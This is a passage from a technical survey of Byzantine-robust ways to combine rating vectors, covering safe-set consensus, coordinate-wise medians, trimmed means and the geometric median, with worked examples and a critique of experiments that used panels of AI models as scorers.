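| No combiner, messages on time | The larger of 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1 | 31 | 111 |
| No combiner, unlimited delays | (d + 2)f + 1 | 31 | 121 |

In each round of approximate agreement, participants exchange vectors, compute a safe set and move to a point inside it. They repeat this until their vectors are close enough. In *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026), each participant moves to the centre of the smallest ball containing its safe set. This multiplies the spread of honest vectors by at most 0.71 per round, compared with 0.94 for the best earlier method. Reducing the spread by a factor of 100 takes at most 14 rounds instead of 69, although the two methods measure spread slightly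 differently.

### The safe set in the four-rater example

Suppose the faulty rater reports (1, 0, 0). The honest raters report (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and the safe set follows from leaving out each rater in turn:

- Without the faulty rater, everyone gives kindness and freedom at least 1/6 each, so the result must too.
- Without the second rater, nobody gives kindness more than 1/6.
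- Without the third rater, nobody gives freedom more than 1/6.

Kindness and freedom must therefore get exactly 1/6 each, which leaves 2/3 for honesty. The result, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), is the first honest rater's vector. It also passes the remaining test, which leaves out the first rater, because it equals 0.6 times the faulty report plus 0.2 times each of the other two honest reports, so the safe set is this single point.

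The safe point is 0.41 from the honest average, while the plain mean of all four reports, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), is only 0.20 away. The mean also lies inside the honest triangle, so it satisfies convex validity on these reports, but this can't be checked without knowing which rater is faulty. If the second rater were the faulty one, no honest rater would give kindness more than 1/6, and the mean would give it 1/4. The safe point satisfies convex validity whichever rater is faulty, although its error is larger in this case.

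With a panel this small, the faulty rater can choose any result inside the honest triangle, because reporting a vector there shrinks the safe set to that vector. It cannot move the result outside the triangle. If it reports (3, −1, −1), the safe point stays at (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), while the mean moves 0.82 from the honest average. In this example, if a range check already excludes reports with negative weights, the mean is never further from the honest average than the safe point is. The safe set then protects comparisons on which all the honest raters agree, but it doesn't improve accuracy.

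Suppose instead that there are seven raters, with two honest raters holding each of the three honest views and one faulty rater. Leaving out any single honest rater no longer removes a view, so every group's hull contains the whole honest triangle. The safe set is then exactly the triangle, whatever the faulty rater sends, and its centre is the honest average. For larger f, the safe set still equals the honest hull if at least f + 1 honest raters hold each of the views at its corners. The minimum of (d + 1)f + 1 raters guarantees only that some safe point exists.

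The combiner can also choose a whole region instead of a single point. In Tseng and Vaidya's *Byzantine Convex Consensus* (2013), participants agree on a region inside the honest hull. For value vectors, a region could show which decisions depend on the choice of point. If one option scores higher than another at every corner of the region, it scores higher everywhere inside it.

### Computing a safe point

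Vaidya and Garg find a safe point with a *linear program*, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. The unknowns are the d numbers in the result and, for each group of n − f reports, the n − f weights that express the result as an average of that group. The conditions are:

- the weighted average of each group's reports equals the result;
- each group's weights sum to one;
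- no weight is negative.

The program has d + C(n, f) × (n − f) unknowns, where C(n, f) is the number of ways to choose which f reports to leave out. The four-rater example has 15 unknowns. For ten values and the minimum number of raters, the size grows as follows:

| Faulty raters | Raters | Groups | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 142 |
| 2 | 23 | 253 | 5,323 |
| 3 | 34 | 5,984 | 185,514 |
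| 10 | 111 | About 52 trillion | About 5,200 trillion |

If f is fixed, computing time grows only polynomially in n and d, but if f grows with the panel, the program soon becomes impossible to run. Computing the safe set is still the slowest step in Melnyk's 2026 method.

Faster methods exist, but they tolerate fewer faulty raters. They work by finding a point deep inside the cloud of reports. If every flat cut leaves more than f reports on the point's side, the point must be inside the honest raters' range. If it were outside, some group of n − f reports would have a hull that excluded it, and a flat cut between the point and that hull would leave at most f reports on the point's side.

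Dutta and Pisula (2026), in *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension*, compare algorithms for finding such points. One of these, by Har-Peled and Jones, starts with a working set that is a copy of the reports. It repeatedly draws d + 2 points from the set at random, splits them into two groups whose hulls intersect, and replaces a point in the set with one from the intersection. If the new point lies on one side of a cut, at least two of the drawn points must lie on that side too. When few points lie beyond a cut, drawing two of them is much less likely than removing one, so the sparse outer regions gradually lose their points.

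This method is fast, but it guarantees safety only when the faulty share is below about 1/(2(d + 2)²). For ten values that is 1 in 288, so ten faulty raters would require more than 2,880 raters instead of 111. For the Moral Machine data, the number of faulty raters the method could tolerate falls from 54,324 to about 1,000. Dutta and Pisula raise the tolerable share to roughly 1/(d log d log log d), up to an unspecified constant, and their method's running time grows a little faster than d⁵. Both methods are randomised and have a small chance of failing.

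### Weaker guarantees that need just as many raters

Because the requirement grows with d, Xiang and Vaidya looked for weaker forms of convex validity that might need fewer raters. One form, *k-relaxed consensus*, requires that, for any k of the d values, the result's weights on those values form a weighted average of the honest raters' weights on them. The result then respects every unanimous comparison between options that differ on at most k values. With k = 1 this is box validity, which takes only 2f + 1 raters with a trusted combiner.

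One might expect the requirement to rise gradually with k, but it jumps to (d + 1)f + 1 as soon as k is 2. Their proof works for any number of values. With three attributes scored from 0 to 4, a version of it uses four raters, one of whom may be faulty:

- Rater 1: (4, 3, 3)
- Rater 2: (2, 4, 3)
- Rater 3: (2, 2, 4)
- Rater 4: (0, 0, 0)

If rater 1 is faulty, no honest rater scores the first attribute above 2, so the result's first score must be at most 2. If rater 2 is faulty, no honest rater scores the second attribute above the first, and if rater 3 is faulty, none scores the third above the second. Any rater could be the faulty one, so the result must meet all these conditions, and its third score must be at most 2. But if rater 4 is faulty, every honest rater scores the third attribute at least 3. No result can satisfy all four conditions, even though each involves only one or two attributes.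 At least five raters are therefore necessary, the same number as for full convex validity.

The other weaker form is *distance-relaxed consensus*, in which the result may lie up to a distance δ outside the honest hull. If δ is fixed in advance, the required number of raters again stays the same. Xiang and Vaidya take the earlier construction with d unit vectors and the zero vector, and replace each 1 with a number larger than 2dδ. Leaving out each of the first d raters in turn forces every number in the result to be at most δ, but leaving out the last rater forces at least one number to be greater than δ. No result can meet both conditions, and this holds for any fixed δ because the reports can be made as large as needed.

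That argument needs reports of unlimited size, so it does not apply to weights that sum to one. A fixed slack is still of little use for such weights. Suppose each of d raters, one of whom may be faulty, gives all their weight to a different value. If the result may exceed the honest range by at most δ on each weight, then no weight can be greater than δ, and the weights can sum to one only if δ is at least 1/d, the average weight. A slack that large would let the result give an average weight to a value that every honest rater gave zero.

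### Slack that depends on the reports

Slack does help when it grows with the disagreement among the honest raters. Xiang and Vaidya's method widens the hull of every group of n − f reports by the same distance and finds the smallest distance at which all the widened hulls share a point. If the honest raters agree completely, the method returns exactly the vector they reported.

With one faulty rater, at least three values (d), and between 4 and d + 1 raters (n), the required slack, or how far the result may lie outside the honest hull, is less than the largest distance between two honest reports divided by n − 2. It is also less than half the smallest distance between two honest reports. For ten values, full convex validity takes 12 raters. With 11, the slack is less than a ninth of the largest honest distance, and with 4 it is less than half of that distance. For two or more faulty raters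 (f), a bound has been proved only for exactly (d + 1)f raters, one fewer than full convex validity takes. For smaller panels there is only a conjecture.

Two papers from 2026 do better by replacing the convex hull with a ball. In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) use the smallest ball that contains all the honest reports. Keeping the result inside this ball still takes many raters. They argue that (d + 1)f − d are too few when f is at least d − 1. But if the result may lie up to √2 times the ball's radius from its centre, an honest majority is enough for any number of values. With ten values and ten faulty raters, that means 21 raters instead of 111.

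A theorem in Milentijević and Schmid's *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (2026) shows why the number of values doesn't matter. To guarantee that all the sets share a point, Helly's theorem requires every d + 1 of them to share one. For balls, it is enough that every β of them share a point, for some β of at least 2, if every radius is then enlarged by a factor of √(β/(β − 1)). If n is greater than βf, any β groups of n − f reports have a report in common, so their balls share a point. The factor is 1.41 with an honest majority (β = 2), 1.22 with more than 3f raters, and 1.12 with more than 5f. Without a trusted combiner, errors build up over the rounds, and Milentijević and Schmid obtain a factor of 2.45 with more than 3f participants, or 6.32 with more than 4f when messages may be delayed.

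Using a ball removes the protection for unanimous comparisons, because a ball extends equally far in every direction. In the four-rater example, the smallest ball around the honest reports is centred on the honest average and has a radius of 0.41. Enlarging it by a factor of 1.22 permits a result 0.50 from the honest average, which is further than any point in the honest triangle is. Some vectors in the enlarged ball give honesty a slightly negative weight, although every honest rater gives it at least 1/6.

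*Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) reduces the requirement to 3f + 1 participants by assuming that they can check whether an input is valid. That assumption might suit sensor readings or calculations, but it is hard to apply to value vectors, since no outside test can establish how much someone cares about freedom.

Using fewer values reduces the number of raters needed without allowing any slack. If a combiner merges ten weights into five by adding related ones, tolerating ten faulty raters takes 51 raters instead of 101. The result still respects every unanimous comparison that treats the merged values alike, but it cannot settle trade-offs between values that were merged together.

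## Medians and trimmed means taken value by value

Box validity, which keeps each weight between the lowest and highest honest weights on that value, often takes far fewer raters than convex validity. The simplest way to achieve it is to combine each value separately, ignoring the rest of the list. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules of this kind for merging the vectors that many computers send while training a model together. Both rules begin by sorting:

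1. Take one value, such as honesty, and put the n weights that raters gave it in order.
2. For the *coordinate-wise median*, take the middle weight, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even. For the *coordinate-wise trimmed mean*, drop the f lowest and f highest weights and average the rest.
3. Do the same for every other value and put the d results together in one vector.

Suppose five raters, one of whom may be faulty, give honesty weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The median is 0.3. The trimmed mean drops 0.1 and 0.9 and averages the rest, which gives 0.4. The median is a trimmed mean that drops all but the middle one or two weights.

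### Why the result stays in the honest range

*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a short proof that the trimmed mean stays within the range of the honest weights. If a faulty weight is higher than every honest weight, only other faulty weights can be above it, so it is among the f highest and the rule drops it. The same argument works at the low end. Every remaining weight therefore lies in the honest range, and so does their average. At least one weight remains whenever n is greater than 2f. The proof also covers the median, because dropping f weights from each end never removes the middle one or two.

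Because the proof deals with one value at a time, both rules tolerate ten faulty raters out of 21, however many values are on the list. The analysis in *Phocas* (2018) also allows the faulty raters to differ from value to value. If there are only five raters and each mistypes the weight of a different value, all five are faulty under the Byzantine model. But each value has only one wrong weight, so each median still lies between correct weights.

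A lemma in *Phocas* also shows that the median stays near the middle of the honest weights when few raters are faulty. With 101 raters, ten of them faulty, the median is the 51st lowest weight. At most ten of the 50 weights below it are faulty, so the median lies between the 41st and 51st lowest of the 91 honest weights.

*Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) proves that, on each value, the trimmed mean's distance from the honest average is at most 3f/(n − 2f) times the largest distance between an honest weight and that average. With 100 raters and f = 10, the factor is 0.375. With f = 20 it is 1, and the bound already follows from box validity, because a result in the honest range can't be further from the average than the most extreme honest weight.

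### Choosing between the two rules

The trimmed mean requires an estimate of f, and an estimate that is too low can leave faulty reports in the average. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) notes that faulty reports can push the result arbitrarily far if the rule trims fewer reports at either end than there are faulty ones. For example, if two raters enter a million and the rule drops one report from each end, one of those values stays in the average. The estimate should count only the faulty raters who actually report. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that when few machines take part in a training round, trimming may remove too few faulty values or discard honest ones needed for the average.

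The median avoids this choice, but it can be far from the honest average even when nobody is faulty. If 60 people give all their weight to honesty and 40 give it all to kindness, the median is (1, 0), the average is (0.6, 0.4), and a trimmed mean with f = 10 is (0.625, 0.375).

Yin and colleagues found a related difference between the median and the trimmed mean when n machines each hold k data points and a share α of the machines is faulty. For a standard class of training problems, no method can achieve an error of lower order than α/√k + 1/√(nk). The trimmed mean achieves this order, ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of values in each vector. Their bound for the median has an extra term of order 1/k, which adding machines does not reduce.

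Neither rule guarantees good results when honest raters differ widely. Cambus and colleagues tested a related rule in simulations with ten machines. For each value, the rule takes the midpoint of the overlap between the trimmed range and the range of the candidate averages. When the machines held similar data, accuracy was above 90% even with three faulty machines. When each machine held only two kinds of digit, accuracy was 76% with one faulty machine and 57% with two, and training failed with three, even though most of the machines were not faulty.

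### The four-rater example

Vaidya and Garg use the four-rater example to show that handling each value separately can break convex validity. If the faulty rater reports (0, 0, 0), the weights on each value are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so the median is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). The trimmed mean is the same, because dropping one weight from each end leaves the middle two. The result sums to 1/2 rather than 1, so it lies outside the convex hull of the honest vectors. Used as a budget, it would leave half the money unspent. Doubling every weight brings the sum back to 1, but it gives the honest average only because the example is symmetric.

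A range check would reject (0, 0, 0). If the faulty rater reports (1, 0, 0) instead, the weights on honesty are 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 1, with a median of 5/12. The medians for kindness and freedom are both 1/6. These medians sum to 3/4, and rescaling them gives (5/9, 2/9, 2/9). This vector is 0.27 from the average of the honest raters, while the plain mean of all the raters is 0.20 from it. If the combiner doesn't check ranges, the faulty rater can send (3, −1, −1), which moves the mean much further but leaves the median unchanged.

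With an even number of raters, the result also depends on how the combiner chooses between the two middle weights. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) takes the lower one, and warns that a choice that varies with the reports can undermine the median's protection against strategic raters. In the four-rater example, with (1, 0, 0) as the faulty report, the choice makes a large difference:

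| Rule | Result | Rescaled to sum to one | Distance from honest average | Does the rescaled result satisfy box validity whichever rater is faulty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.20 | No |
| Median, lower middle weight | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | No |
| Median, midpoint | (5/12, 1/6, 1/6) | (5/9, 2/9, 2/9) | 0.27 | No |
| Median, upper middle weight | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.41 | Yes |

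### What rescaling costs

Rescaling can break box validity. In the four-rater example, the rescaled vector (5/9, 2/9, 2/9) gives kindness 2/9. If the second rater were the faulty one, no honest rater would give kindness more than 1/6.

The failure can be much worse with more values. Suppose three honest raters divide their weight among honesty, kindness, freedom and fairness:

- (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0)
- (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0)
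- (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6)

The median is (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) after rescaling. Honesty gets all the weight, although every rater gave it 0.4.

Cambus and colleagues prove that any rule satisfying box validity must choose each weight from the range that remains after trimming, because a weight higher than n − f of the reports might be higher than every honest report. Here, with three raters and f = 1, those ranges contain only (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which sums to 0.4. So no rule can guarantee box validity whichever rater is faulty and also return weights that sum to one.

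When there are three or more values, guaranteeing both requirements takes df + 1 raters, as many as convex validity does. With only df raters, each value might have just f supporters, and trimming would give every value a weight of zero. With df + 1, any point in the safe set meets both requirements. So 2f + 1 raters are enough only if the combined weights don't have to sum to one.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

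If the combiner only uses the weights to compare options, their sum doesn't matter, but their proportions do. Suppose five raters score the importance of honesty, kindness and freedom from 0 to 1:

- Two honest raters: (1, 0, 0)
- Two honest raters: (0, 1, 1)
- The faulty rater: (0, 1, 0)

The honest raters are split evenly on every value, so the faulty rater decides each median. The result is (0, 1, 0).

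Now suppose an option has one more unit of honesty than its rival, one less of kindness and two more of freedom, a difference of (1, −1, 2). All four honest raters score it 1 higher than the rival, the third and fourth because they lose 1 on kindness and gain 2 on freedom. But its score under the median is 1 lower than the rival's, so using the median means rejecting an option that all four honest raters prefer.

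Each of the four honest raters gives kindness and freedom equal weight, but the median does not. The median is computed separately for each value, so its weight on kindness comes from one pair of raters and its weight on freedom from the other.

The plain mean, (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), scores the option higher by 0.6. The trimmed mean with f = 1 is (1/3, 2/3, 1/3), which also gets the comparison right. But trimming can still reverse a preference shared by every rater, even when none of them is faulty. In the example with four values, the trimmed mean equals the median, and an option that exceeds its rival by (−1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.2 higher for every rater but 0.4 lower under the combined weights.

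Five raters are enough for convex validity with three values and one faulty rater. In the five-rater example, the safe set is the line segment between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the preferred option scores higher by 1 at every point on it.

For a single pair of options, the combiner can instead compute each rater's score difference and then take the median of those differences. Here the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the median is 1. When n is greater than 2f, the median agrees with any preference that all honest raters share. But this method is effectively a majority vote on each pair, so with three or more options the results can form a cycle.

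### Faults hidden across attributes

The faulty report (0, 1, 0) would be hard to spot one value at a time, because for each value, two honest raters gave the same weight as the faulty report. Only the combination is unusual, since no honest rater gives kindness and freedom different weights.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) gives an example of a faulty model in a panel of AI models that score answers. The correct scores on two attributes are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, and the faulty model reports (0, 5). The report is a distance of 3.54 from the correct scores, but each score is within the scale, so a range check would accept it. The example shows the weakness of a range check better than that of the median. If the other models' scores are near 2.5, then 0 and 5 are the most extreme scores on their attributes, and trimming drops both.

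Acharya and colleagues also tested panels of three models on three datasets, including HelpSteer2. They replaced up to 50% of the models' reports with faulty ones of four types: all zeros, reversed scores, very large random numbers, and scores each set at random to the lowest or highest possible value. For the first three types, the coordinate-wise median performed about as well as a rule based on distances between whole vectors, but it performed worse for the fourth.

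That result is weaker evidence about hidden faults than it appears. One dataset has a single score per answer, so it has no combinations of scores to examine. On the others, if only one of the three models is faulty, each median score lies within the range of the two honest scores. But at a fault rate of 30%, assuming independent faults, at least two models are faulty on about 22% of answers, and box validity is no longer guaranteed. Much of the difference may come from those answers.

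### When to combine values separately

Value-by-value rules suit scores that people use separately. For example, if a developer removes answers with low coherence in one check and answers with high verbosity in another, an unusual combination of the two scores does no harm. The rules are riskier when a system adds the weighted scores together, because the result then depends on the trade-offs between values.

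The choice of values also matters because, as *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* stresses, this median depends on the coordinate system. In the five-rater example, suppose the combiner records honesty, kindness, and the difference between freedom and kindness. The median difference is 0, because all four honest raters report 0. Converting back gives (0, 1, 1), which accepts the option that the original median rejected, even though the raters' opinions are the same. If the most important trade-off is known beforehand, raters can therefore report it directly.

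These rules also suit small panels. With five attributes, three raters are enough to tolerate one faulty rater under box validity, while convex validity requires seven. Some common faults are also easy to trim because they are extreme on every attribute. For example, Acharya and colleagues recorded zeros for all attributes when a program could not read a model's reply, which happened with about 0.6% of replies on HelpSteer2.

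The bounds are also simple to work with. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that when a rule handles each value separately, a robustness bound for one value carries over to the whole vector, including the bound on squared error, κ.

These rules are also easy to explain. With an odd number of raters, every weight in the median is a number that someone reported, and anyone with the sorted list can check it. A city that must justify its priorities to residents may reasonably prefer this to a more accurate rule that few of them could check. On a small panel, the combiner can test whether the median lies in the safe set. If it does, the median cannot reverse a preference that all the honest raters share.

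## The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports. It treats each report as a whole, unlike rules that combine each value separately. When each report has only one value, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several values, the point is unique unless all the reports lie on one line, as Minsker notes in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013).

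### Every rater pulls with equal force

In both the mean and the geometric median, each rater in effect pulls the result straight towards their own report, and the result settles where the pulls cancel. Under the mean, the pull grows in proportion to the distance, so a rater can pull harder by reporting a more distant vector. Under the geometric median, every rater pulls with one unit of force at any distance. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call this "one voter, one vote with a unit force". A faulty rater can therefore choose the direction of their pull but not its strength, though a rater can still gain by misreporting to change the direction.

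The result may fall exactly on one of the reports. It stays there if the net pull of the other raters is at most one unit, because that rater's own pull can balance it.

This happens in the four-rater example when the faulty rater reports (1, 0, 0). At the first honest report, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the other two honest raters pull in directions 60 degrees apart, with a combined force of 1.73. The faulty rater pulls in the opposite direction with a force of 1, which leaves 0.73. The first rater can offset a force of up to 1, so the geometric median is the first honest report.

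| Fourth rater's report | Geometric median | Distance from honest average | Distance for the plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0, 0) | About (0.64, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.36 | 24.92 |
| (3, −1, −1) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The geometric median is far better than the mean when the faulty report is an extreme outlier, but worse when the report passes a range check. The honest raters here are far apart because each favours a different value, so a single extra vote is enough to move the median to one of their vectors.

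### Computing it

No general formula gives the geometric median of several values directly. If the result does not sit on a report, setting the sum of the pulls to zero and rearranging shows that it is a weighted average of the reports, in which each report's weight is one divided by its distance from the result. Those distances depend on the result itself, so the combiner has to start with a guess and improve it. Endre Weiszfeld published this method in 1937. The version that Acharya and colleagues use goes as follows:

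1. Start at the plain mean of the reports.
2. Measure the distance from the current point to each report. If a distance is smaller than a tiny number η, use η instead.
3. Give each report a weight of one divided by that distance.
4. Move to the weighted average of the reports.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the point moves by less than a chosen tolerance ε.

In the four-rater example with the faulty report (1, 0, 0), the mean gives honesty a weight of 0.50. The first honest report is closest to the mean, so it counts for 48% of the average in the first round, while the faulty report counts for 16%. The weight on honesty rises to 0.54 after that round, then to 0.57 and 0.59, and the gap to the final value of 0.67 shrinks by about a quarter each time.

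The number η keeps the program from dividing by zero when the point lands exactly on a report. But if the starting mean coincides with a report, that report's weight is so large that the point barely moves, and if η is smaller than ε, the program may stop there even though the report is not the geometric median. *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth* (Vardi and Zhang, 2000) handles a point that sits on a report differently, by leaving that report out and averaging the others.

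The calculation takes little compute. With 111 raters and ten values, one round takes about 1,110 subtractions and a similar amount of other arithmetic. The linear program for a safe point is impossible to run on a panel that size.

### How far faulty raters can move it

Minsker proved a bound on the geometric median that holds wherever the faulty reports are. If all but a share α of the reports lie within a distance r of some point, and α is less than one half, then the geometric median lies within r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of that point.

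| Share of other reports, α | Largest possible distance, as a multiple of r |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 1.34 |
| 0.45 | 1.74 |

If 30% of raters are faulty and every honest rater is within r of the honest average, the geometric median is at most 1.11r from that average, even though the combiner doesn't know where it is. If all the honest raters report the same vector, r is zero and the geometric median is that vector, so it satisfies strong validity whenever most raters are honest. Unlike the trimmed mean, the geometric median doesn't require the combiner to estimate f.

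The proof balances the pulls:

1. Let D be the distance from the geometric median to the chosen point, and suppose that D is greater than r. Seen from the geometric median, the ball of radius r around the point fits inside a cone. The sine of the angle between the cone's axis and its edge is r/D.
2. Every rater in the ball pulls into this cone, so at least √(1 − r²/D²) of their unit of force acts along the axis. Together, these raters pull towards the point with a force of at least (1 − α)n√(1 − r²/D²).
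3. The remaining αn raters can resist with a force of at most αn.
4. The pulls cancel at the geometric median, so (1 − α)√(1 − r²/D²) is at most α. Solving for D gives the guarantee.

In the four-rater example, α is 1/4 and r is 0.41, so the limit is 0.43. The actual distance with the faulty report (1, 0, 0) is 0.41, close to that limit.

The factor cannot be smaller. Acharya and colleagues describe a case that reaches it, in which all the faulty raters report the same vector and the geometric median equals that vector. When 30% of raters are faulty, the vector is only 1.11r from the centre, barely further out than the outermost honest raters, so the most damaging reports can look ordinary. The guaranteed limit on the error is also proportional to r, which tends to grow with the number of values.

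The breakdown point follows from the same balance of forces. If the result were very far from all the honest reports, every honest rater would pull it back in almost the same direction, with a total force close to n − f. The faulty raters could resist with a force of at most f, so the result stays within some bound as long as they are a minority. Once half the raters are faulty, they can all send the same distant vector and hold the result near it. The breakdown point is therefore half the raters, rounded up to a whole number, such as two out of three or three out of five. No rule has a higher breakdown point if adding the same vector to every report also adds that vector to its result.

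### Leaving the honest raters' hull

The geometric median is a weighted average of all the reports, so it always lies in their convex hull. But the faulty reports also get some weight, and this can pull the result out of the honest raters' hull. Suppose five raters divide one unit of weight among honesty, kindness and freedom:

- Two honest raters: (1, 0, 0)
- Two honest raters: (0, 1, 0)
- The faulty rater: (0, 0, 1)

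The honest raters' pulls along the line between their two positions cancel, so the faulty rater can pull the result some way off that line. The geometric median is about (0.43, 0.43, 0.15), which gives freedom 15% of the weight. Every honest rater gave freedom no weight, so the result violates box validity as well as convex validity. The plain mean is only slightly worse, giving freedom 20%.

Suppose an option has one more unit of freedom than its rival but 0.1 less of each of the other values. All four honest raters score it 0.1 lower than the rival, but it scores 0.06 higher under the geometric median. Any point in the safe set would have correctly ranked it below the rival.

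Four reports on three values that sum to one are a special case because they lie on a plane. If one report is inside the triangle formed by the other three, it is the geometric median, because the unit pulls from the three surrounding reports have a net force of at most one. If the reports form a quadrilateral, the geometric median is the point where the diagonals cross, which minimises the total distance to each pair of opposite corners. If at most one rater is faulty, these are also the safe points, so the geometric median and the safe set gave the same answer in the four-rater example. This agreement doesn't extend to larger panels.

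### Large groups can take everything

Although each person pulls with equal force, the geometric median does not give a minority a proportional say. In the 60–40 split between honesty and kindness, it gives honesty all the weight, as the coordinate-wise median does, because 60 units of force exceed 40. With three values, a group's value can get all the weight even if the group is not a majority. Suppose 47 people support only honesty, 27 only kindness and 26 only freedom. The last two groups pull in different directions, so their combined force is 45.9, which is less than honesty's 47. The result is (1, 0, 0), although 53 people gave honesty no weight.

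Minsker's main use of the geometric median avoids much of this. He splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the geometric median of the group averages. If 1,000 people with a 60–40 split form 50 random groups of 20, most group averages are near (0.6, 0.4), so the result is too. But this method tolerates fewer faulty raters. One faulty rater can ruin a whole group's average, so 25 faulty raters in different groups, 2.5% of the total, could move the result arbitrarily far.

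For short lists of values, a coordinate-wise median of the group averages may work just as well. In Minsker's comparison at 90% confidence, the geometric median has the better error bound only for lists of 165 or more values. These are upper bounds rather than measured errors, but they give no reason to prefer the geometric median for a list of five or ten values.

### Panels of AI models

The distance-based rule that Acharya and colleagues tested on panels of AI models was the geometric median. The usual rule for such panels is the mean. They had 13 openly available models, with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters, score material from three datasets:

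- HelpSteer2: 1,000 answers with human scores from 0 to 4 on five attributes
- UltraFeedback: 1,000 answers with scores from 1 to 5 on four attributes, which an AI model, GPT-4, had supplied
- HelpSteer3: 100 comparisons of two answers in various languages, each with one score from −4 to 4

The experiment used four panels of three models each, with combined sizes of about 21, 38, 53 and 89 billion parameters. Each rule's error was the root-mean-square difference from the reference scores when 10% to 50% of individual reports were made faulty.

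| Injected fault | Geometric median compared with the mean | Compared with the coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Within about 0.3 points | About the same |
| Reversed scores | Within about 0.3 points | About the same |
| Each score set at random to the lowest or highest value | Smaller error at every rate | Smaller error |
| Very large random numbers | Error 10 to 1,000 times smaller | About the same |

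The third fault gives the best evidence for the geometric median, because reports with this fault pass a range check. On HelpSteer2, at a fault rate of 30%, the panel with 38 billion parameters had an error of 1.18 under the geometric median and about 1.45 under the mean.

Acharya and colleagues also stress that this small panel beat the largest single model, whose error was 1.55 with the same share of faulty reports. This is a weak test of the large model, because a single rater has no other raters to offset its faults. Averaging the small panel's reports already lowers the error to 1.45, so roughly a quarter of the improvement comes simply from having three raters.

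The results for very large numbers are the least informative, although they are the most dramatic. At a fault rate of 40% on HelpSteer2, the 89-billion panel's error was about 4,951 under the mean and 9.2 under the geometric median. Even the geometric median's result is useless on a scale from 0 to 4, since always answering 2 would give a far smaller error. A range check would also reject nearly all these reports, because each faulty number has less than a one-in-ten chance of falling on the scale.

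### Two faulty raters out of three

The geometric median failed at these rates because a panel of three can tolerate only one faulty rater. If each report has an independent 40% chance of being faulty, at least two of the three are faulty 35% of the time.

All-zero reports show the consequences most clearly. Suppose the honest models give exactly the correct scores and the faulty ones report zeros. With one faulty rater, the two honest ones outvote it and the geometric median is exactly right. With two, the zeros win and the result is zero on every attribute. The mean instead loses a third of the correct score for each faulty rater. Averaged over many answers, the errors are as follows:

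| Share of faulty reports | Chance that at least two of three are faulty | Mean's error, as a share of the correct score | Geometric median's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59% | 0.01% | 4% | 1% |
| 3.38% | 0.3% | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 22% | 40% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% | 71% |

By this measure, the mean is the better rule once more than one report in six is faulty. The calculation leaves out ordinary disagreement between honest models, but it helps explain why the study found so little difference between the rules when the faulty reports were all zeros. The coordinate-wise median gives the same results as the geometric median here.

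### Natural faults and ordinary noise

Acharya and colleagues observed the first two rates in the table without injecting anything. These are the average shares of unreadable replies, which count as zeros, on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. UltraFeedback had no unreadable replies. The lowest injected rate, 10%, is about 17 times the HelpSteer2 rate and three times the HelpSteer3 rate.

The paper also cites a 33% failure rate on HelpSteer3 and attributes it to the smallest model, but this conflicts with its own chart, where the 13 models average 3.38% and the highest rate is 16%. The 33% more likely belongs to one of three further models that were used only on HelpSteer3 and were not on any panel. Models may also have natural faults other than unreadable replies, such as flattering or confusing attributes, but the study did not count how often these occurred.

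When no faults were injected, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's and at most 6.4% higher. Acharya and colleagues consider this a small increase to accept in exchange for protection against faults. But they don't describe removing the models' own unreadable replies from these runs. If those replies stayed in, the runs already included natural faults of this kind, and the mean's error was usually slightly lower despite them.

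As a control, the team replaced reports with the reference scores plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. All three rules became more accurate as the share of noisy reports rose, and the mean did slightly best. The team concludes that the geometric median helps against faults that lean in one direction but not against imprecision alone. That matches the theory, but the test was easy. The noise was centred on the reference scores, so the injected reports were more accurate than the real ones, and the errors fell as more were added.

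### What the theorems say about small panels

Acharya and colleagues prove that a single faulty rater can make the mean's error arbitrarily large, however many raters are on the panel. Both this proof and the earlier proof that one rater controls the mean assume that reports can be of any size, so clipping scores to a fixed scale bounds the error. No model's score on HelpSteer2 was more than one point outside the scale, so the data contain nothing like the very large numbers in the experiment.

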